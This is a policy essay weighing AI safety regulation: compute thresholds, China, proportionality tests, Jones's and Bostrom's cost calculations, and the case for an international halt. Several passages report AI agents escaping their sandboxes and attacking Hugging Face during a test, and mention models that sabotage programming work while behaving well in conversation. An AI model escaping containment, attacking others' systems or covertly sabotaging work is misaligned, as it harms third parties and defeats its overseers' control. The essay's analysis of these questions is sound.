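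Amodei replies that the rules he supports apply entirely or mainly to frontier companies. That is a good answer if the law defines "frontier" narrowly. Hot Air repeats a claim that sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress set the threshold at 10²⁵ computing operations, the same as in Europe, although current frontier models use about 10²⁷. If the claim is right, the law would cover developers using a hundredth of the leaders' computing power. It would still have exempted DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10²⁴. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶, and lawmakers could set it higher or adjust it every year.

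The critics disagree about how Anthropic would gain. Hot Air quotes two posts. One accuses Amodei of slowing his competitors so that Anthropic stays ahead, and the other accuses him of making them wait so that Anthropic can catch up. A waiting period applies to whoever has advanced the frontier, so it would delay the leader and could help the company in second place. That makes it an odd way to protect a lead, though it might well protect the whole leading group from a newcomer.

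The choice of evaluators is a better reason for suspicion. Few people outside the companies have the skills to inspect them, and Hot Air objects that many of these people belong to the same movement as Anthropic's founders. Hot Air's personal insinuations prove nothing about METR's work, which has embarrassed Anthropic more than once. Still, an examiner should not depend on the goodwill of the company it examines. A law could instead have a public agency appoint the evaluators and pay them from a levy on all developers.

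Le Pogam also asks who would control the regulator, since officials who can stop a training run could use that power to punish a company they dislike. Amodei's June proposal limited the power to four named risks and called for protection against political favouritism. His November version adds a defined administrative process but gives officials far more decisions to make. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, would rather have developers police themselves. Self-policing avoids the abuse of public power but leaves each company in the position of A or B in the table.

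### China

An American law would not bind Chinese developers, which published the weights of new flagship models nearly every month in 2026, according to Freedom Bunker. It reports that one of these models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 4 November and scored 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on an index of capabilities. Astra was then two months old, which suggests a smaller gap than Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months, but the comparison rests on a single index and leaves out the more capable models that American companies have not released.

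If Amodei's estimate is right, a single 75-day wait would use up between a fifth and two-fifths of the American lead, assuming the waiting company made no progress in the meantime. Repeating the wait for every new generation could eventually use up all of it. Amodei would therefore combine pacing with tighter controls on chip exports and on Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei estimates and that the United States has time for reasonable precautions.

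Export controls may preserve the lead, but they also increase what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. So does President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins", which implies that coming second is defeat. When Amodei called for a slowdown in a September essay, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook.

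The American and Chinese governments share some of the concern. China's own AI safety framework warns that AI has begun to accelerate its own development, and the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Each side could learn of the other's accidents through a hotline, but to learn whether the other is holding back, it would need inspections or measurements that both accept. Chinese companies are unlikely to admit American evaluators while Washington is trying to cut off their supply of chips.

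## Whether the precautions are proportionate to the risk

A law that makes every frontier developer wait, admit evaluators or stop a training run burdens both the companies and the people who would have benefited from better models sooner. The law is proportionate if that burden matches the risk it removes. People who accept the same estimates of the burden and the risk can still disagree about whether the law is proportionate, because they apply different tests.

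### Three tests of proportionality

Under cost-benefit analysis, a company or regulator adopts a precaution if it costs less than the harm it averts. The harm averted is the size of the possible harm multiplied by how much the precaution reduces its probability.

British safety law can require a precaution even when the burden of taking it outweighs the risk. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal considered whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. It held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble of preventing it, and may leave out a precaution only if there is "a gross disproportion between them", according to *ALARP "at a glance"* by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. British safety cases follow the principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably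 practicable" (ALARP).

To apply the rule, HSE divides the cost of a precaution by its benefit. If the result exceeds a "disproportion factor", the company may do without the precaution. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* sets no single factor, but requires it to be above 1 and to depend on things such as the severity of the consequences. HSE acknowledges that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to take into account. SHP Online's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* adds that Edwards was a personal injury claim, not a prosecution, and predates Britain's main safety law of 1974.

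HSE also sorts risks into bands of tolerability. If an industrial activity exposes a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 10,000, HSE treats that risk as unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances, whatever the benefits. Below about 1 in a million, it generally expects no further action. Cost is weighed against risk mainly between these limits.

The precautionary principle allows people to act before they have proof when harm may be serious or irreversible. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the principle forbid every option, since delay carries risks too. If a regulator blocks a medical AI for fear of an accident, patients the AI would have saved may die. Sunstein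 would keep only a narrower rule, for possible catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability.

Suppose that delaying a training run costs a company $5 billion and lowers by 1 percentage point the chance of a cyberattack that would do $300 billion of damage. The delay averts $3 billion in expected damage, so it fails a cost-benefit analysis. Under the British rule, with an illustrative disproportion factor of three, the company would have to accept any cost up to $9 billion, so it should delay. The precautionary principle may not apply, because the world could recover from such an attack.

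The result depends heavily on how much the delay would lower the chance of an attack, which is the hardest figure to measure. A reduction of 2 percentage points would avert $6 billion and pass both calculations, while a reduction of half a point would avert $1.5 billion and fail both.

### When extinction enters the sum

Suppose the same delay also lowers the risk of human extinction by 1 in 10,000. With 8 billion people alive, that would prevent 800,000 deaths on average. The economist Charles Jones writes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that value, the delay would be worth $8 trillion, or 1,600 times its cost. It would still be worth its cost if it lowered the risk by only 1 in 16 million.

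Sceptics distrust such calculations because they would justify almost anything. Nobody can tell whether a delay lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 16 million. Someone could just as easily claim that it raises the risk by that amount, for instance by letting a less careful rival take the lead, and the same calculation would then be a reason not to delay.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a more general reason. Forecasters can base a probability on similar past events, as car insurers do, or on an exact model, as poker players do. They have neither for an AI catastrophe, so their estimates are personal judgements and often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research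 could reveal this. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further observations resolved the uncertainty.

The example also shows why some people want more caution with AI. Astronomers could watch the asteroid without bringing it closer, whereas developers learn about dangerous systems largely by building them. A regulator who leaves extinction out of the calculation because nobody can estimate its probability is in effect treating that probability as zero, which is no better supported than the other estimates.

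The British bands can be applied with a less precise estimate of the risk. A 10 percent risk of extinction spread over 20 years is about 0.5 percent a year for each person, which is 50 times the limit for the public. A regulator who applied the bands to AI would treat that risk as unacceptable without comparing costs and benefits, unless the estimate was at least 50 times too high.

### Resilience instead of restriction

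Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and to stay under human control. They want governments to focus on resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong, and to reject "nonproliferation", their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor think misalignment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, partly because of how organisations adopt technology. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. They regard deception by models as an engineering problem, which developers can address by examining a model's inner workings and using other AI to detect deception.

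The attack on Hugging Face partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because it did little damage and OpenAI repaired its defences. But it happened during a test, before any customer had adopted the agents, so the gradual adoption they rely on had not begun.

Critics of unprecedented precautions have a stronger case against restrictions meant to prevent misuse. A model often cannot tell whether a request is harmful, but email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop a fraudulent message whoever wrote it. Suppliers can also screen orders for dangerous biological materials whether or not the buyer used AI. Restrictions on models protect people only as long as nobody leaks the weights or trains an equivalent model without them. They also leave more of the economy dependent on a few models, so one flaw could affect thousands of products, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread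 to many computers in the 2000s.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that a restriction needs an especially good justification if it responds to harm that has not yet occurred, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal law-making. One of their two American examples is a bill that a senator proposed after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute information about bomb-making on the internet. In the other, the government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations lifted the export restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

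By these criteria, much of what Amodei proposes is less extraordinary than a ban on open models. It would restrict companies before a catastrophe, but Congress would pass it in the ordinary way. A developer is also more directly responsible for the harm when its own agent breaks into someone else's servers than when a customer commits a crime. Kapoor and Narayanan's objections therefore apply much more to limits on who may use a model than to rules for containing agents in training. They accept that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare if it is done well.

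Scher and colleagues, the MIRI researchers who propose a halt, reply that resilience will not be enough. Some technologies, such as biological weapons, may remain much cheaper to use than to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may first have a period when they can use AI to break into critical systems that nobody has yet secured. A superintelligence might also invent weapons for which no defence exists. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects to comparing AI with earlier technologies. AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but it does not follow that AI will continue to resemble those technologies.

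### Critics in industry and government

Some critics think fear of AI is itself harmful. In early 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained of a "doomer narrative" spread by well-respected people, according to The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*. In his view, it encourages rules that would slow the industry and scares people away from investments that would make AI better. This concern is reasonable if reliability comes from further development, since slowing that development would leave the public with today's faulty agents for longer. Nvidia also has a financial interest in avoiding a slowdown, which would reduce its chip sales.

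In government, the main objection has been that restraint would give China the lead. A hostile column in Deseret News describes how the Trump administration refused for 18 months to regulate AI or let the states do so, before it accepted that some oversight might be necessary. The officials' best argument is that a country gains nothing from safe models if others set the terms on which the world uses AI. This is an argument against measures that would make the United States lose its lead, but it has little force against better monitoring and none against protecting model weights from foreign spies.

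Critics who defeat moderate rules may end up with cruder ones. The Indian Express' November column *The AI bubble has lost its bubble-blower. But don’t grieve just yet* reports that current and incoming governors in nine American states had promised or imposed a pause on new data centres, holding up 41 percent of those planned nationally. Such a pause is expensive, and it does nothing to keep an agent inside its sandbox in an existing data centre.

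### How much danger the models add

A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what people could do without it. If a search engine gives a would-be attacker the same help, restricting the model achieves little. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about biological weapons, since information about them is already widely available online.

A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested part of this claim in a laboratory. The researchers gave 153 novices tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but not by enough to rule out chance.

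The result is good evidence against the claim that a mid-2025 model could turn most novices into capable virologists. It is much weaker evidence about small or specialised risks. So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a moderate effect, and the trial did not test whether AI helps someone who already has laboratory skills. The models were also well over a year old by the end of 2026.

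In cybersecurity, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have for years found software flaws far faster than people can. Although anyone could download these tools, they ended up helping defenders most. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the change may not go smoothly this time. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies have weak defences, and programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing do not protect all of them.

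Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks and the escapes by OpenAI's agents show that newer models can find and exploit flaws, and Anthropic's repairs show that defenders benefit too. None of this evidence compares attackers with AI to attackers without it, so it cannot show how much more damage AI will let criminals do.

Marginal risk is a poor measure of the harm agents do by themselves. Nobody at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face, so the attack would not have happened without the agents. All of that harm was additional, even though a human hacker could have done the same thing.

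### What precautions cost and what safety may be worth

Developers have published few figures for the cost of their precautions. OpenAI has reportedly moved 5 to 10 percent of its computing power to safety. For a company that spent $20 billion a year on computing, this would be $1 billion to $2 billion that it could have spent on improving its models. Monitoring adds roughly a fifth to the computing needed to run a model, but some of that may already be included in OpenAI's 5 to 10 percent.

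Customers may lose less than the companies' losses suggest. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, an opinion column, observes that mainstream businesses are adopting AI slowly and that only a few can make full use of the most advanced models. A bank that has yet to build a reliable chatbot from an existing model loses little if the next model arrives two months late, though scientists who use the best models for research lose more.

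Jones estimated how much it would be worth spending on safety. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes the two disasters he has in mind. Someone might use AI to make a virus that kills everyone, or a superintelligence might wipe out humanity itself, perhaps without malice. His rough calculation goes as follows:

1. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head in the United States.
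2. If the danger is spread over the next 20 years, a country could justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year to remove it.
3. How much it should actually spend depends on how much risk the money removes.

Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP because of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. He then built a fuller model and found that, in most of the cases he considered, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was justified, even if people placed no value on future generations.

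Fewer than 10,000 people worldwide work full-time on reducing these risks, according to a Meta employee quoted by Deseret News. If each cost $500,000 a year, the total would be less than $5 billion a year, compared with about $300 billion for one percent of American GDP.

The estimate's weak point is how much risk the money would remove. Jones at first thought the question "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics", DT Next reports. On his figures, spending 1 percent of GDP for 20 years would cost each American about $18,000, so it would have to lower the risk of death by about 0.18 percentage points to be worthwhile. Nobody knows whether it would. There may not be enough good researchers or promising projects to absorb $300 billion a year. But current spending is so far below that sum that safety work could be far less effective than Jones assumes and still deserve several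 times as much money.

### The cost of delay in lives

Spending money on safety need not slow AI development, but a long pause would, and people might die as a result. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence that shared human aims might cure diseases and reverse ageing, so some people it could have saved may die while developers work to make it safer.

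His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 percent.

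This limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the same formula would put the limit at 33 percent. The model also implies that a 3 percent chance of living for many centuries justifies a 97 percent chance of dying now. Few people would accept that risk for themselves, let alone for their children.

Bostrom then considers when to build superintelligence rather than whether to. A simplified version of his calculation uses his figure for daily deaths, which comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.78 percent of the population. If superintelligence would end those deaths, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.78 percentage points. Suppose the risk starts at 10 percent and safety research cuts the remaining risk by a fifth each year. The first year of waiting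 lowers it by 2 points and the fifth by 0.82, but the sixth would lower it by only 0.66, so people should wait five years. If research cut the risk by only a twentieth each year, the first year would lower it by half a point, and waiting would not be worthwhile.

In Bostrom's fuller models, the best wait is usually less than ten years. It is longer if people care less about the distant future, and in the extreme case of very high risk and almost no safety progress, the best choice is never to build superintelligence. Under many of the assumptions he tried, the best course is to move quickly until AI reaches human level and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

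His results count against a halt of several decades, but not against a developer taking six weeks to secure its weights. A pause close to the dangerous level of capability resembles what Amodei wants. A six-week delay at one company would also postpone cures by less than six weeks, since its rivals and its own researchers would keep working.

Bostrom makes clear that the calculation considers only people who are already alive. His earlier essay *Astronomical Waste* argued that preventing extinction is far more valuable than speeding up technology, according to *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, which disagrees with using that argument against faster AI. If future generations count, even a small reduction in extinction risk can justify a long wait. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström finds Bostrom's conclusion abhorrent in the present circumstances.

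Existing people also want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. One participant in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* accepts this but notes that such wishes can support either faster or slower development, since people also want their ageing parents to live. Another weakness of the comparison with surgery is that patients agree to their operations, but nobody has asked most of humanity to agree to the development of superintelligence.

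### Precautions that make the eventual failure worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, take the danger of extinction seriously and argue that safety measures may increase it. The three philosophers imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. If someone hands her chalk when she is four feet off the ground, she will climb higher before she falls and may die instead of breaking a few bones. Their argument about AI has four premises:

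1. A safety failure will happen sooner or later. A failure here means an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

Suppose that without a certain precaution, a weak system fails and kills 10,000 people. With the precaution, a stronger system fails later and kills a million, so the precaution makes the outcome a hundred times worse. But if the precaution had a better than 99 percent chance of preventing the failure for good, it would reduce expected deaths. The argument therefore depends on whether failure is close to certain.

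The philosophers expect some readers to reply that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. They answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment. They add that perfect safety requires ever finer control, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, a single lapse could be disastrous. They give similar answers to people who hope to limit the damage from a failure or learn from it.

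The hope of learning from failures is more reasonable than proponents of unprecedented measures allow. The incidents of 2026 killed nobody, yet developers paused training and repaired their defences afterwards. People can learn from failures that kill far fewer than 10,000 people, provided that precautions do not hide those failures. The proponents' argument is more convincing about precautions that do hide them, such as training that makes a model behave well in conversation while it still sabotages programming work.

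The argument that safety measures encourage risk-taking applies to some precautions more than others. A better sandbox may encourage a company to train a model it would otherwise have considered too dangerous. A delay or a limit on capability has no such effect, because it restricts development directly. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some research and limits on hardware as possible consequences of their argument. They present the argument as a puzzle, in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible conclusion, and invite others to find the faulty premise.

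### The case for an international halt

Scher and colleagues consider a halt the only proportionate response. A 10 percent chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths among people alive today. If the estimate is right, a halt that removed most of the risk would be worth almost any sum of money.

Avoiding the risk might not justify a halt of unlimited length. On Bostrom's assumption that superintelligence would end the 62 million deaths a year, a halt of about 13 years would lead to 800 million deaths, roughly the number expected from a 10 percent risk of killing everyone alive today. Scher and colleagues want to be able to continue a halt for decades. Their case therefore requires at least one of three things to be true: future generations count, superintelligence would not prevent those deaths so quickly, or the true risk is well above 10 percent. They believe the risk is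 that high, and many people would accept the other two claims.

The treaty would be intrusive. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more than 16 advanced chips, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Governments would use their intelligence services to help locate existing chips, and would restrict research on better algorithms.

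The research ban is necessary because the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by about two-thirds each year. A limit on computing alone would soon be too loose, and ordinary home computers might eventually become dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan use the same trend as an argument against restriction. They believe that governments would need more and more control to keep up, and that open models are at most months behind the leading models. Nuclear controls were easier to enforce in one respect, because inspectors could track enriched uranium.

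Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty could help authoritarian governments, would give up America's technological lead and might expose secrets during inspections. They think the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. They would let the restrictions end once alignment researchers had demonstrated success for years and broadly agreed on methods that work. They accept that a pause of about five years might substantially reduce the risk, but doubt that it would be enough.

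Amodei rejects a halt as "infeasible and undesirable" because he fears authoritarian states and does not want to lose the benefits of AI. A proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, falls between the two positions. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group's researchers do not believe people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but want to delay it until 2040. They would slow research, require more openness from companies and spread power among more companies and countries.

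### Where the sides part

Cheap precautions are proportionate by every test, even if the risk of extinction is ignored. Spending $50 million to repair a sandbox is worthwhile if the repair lowers the chance of an attack costing $300 billion by more than 1 in 6,000. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency, early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which they think would help whatever AI turns out to be. The serious disagreement is about long delays and laws that restrict who may build or use powerful models.

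The disagreement is partly about what extra time would achieve. Amodei expects one or two more years to help a great deal, while MIRI's researchers fear that even five would not be enough. In Bostrom's model, people should wait only while safety improves fast enough to make up for the deaths that occur during the wait. The delays of 2026 and 2027 could provide some evidence if companies recorded which problems they solved in those weeks and would otherwise have left unsolved.

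The sides also disagree about whether restrictions can keep capabilities from spreading. If open models continue to match the best private ones within months, a restriction can give a government time for repairs but can't prevent the spread. Most of the money and attention would then need to go to defenders. If the gap widened, or if the most dangerous abilities required computing power that only a few companies had, controlling those companies would achieve much more.

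Other disagreements are about values. A person with an incurable illness has more to lose from a delay than a healthy child, and people who do not yet exist have the most to lose from extinction. Even someone who knew the exact probability of a catastrophe would have to decide how much weight to give each group's interests.
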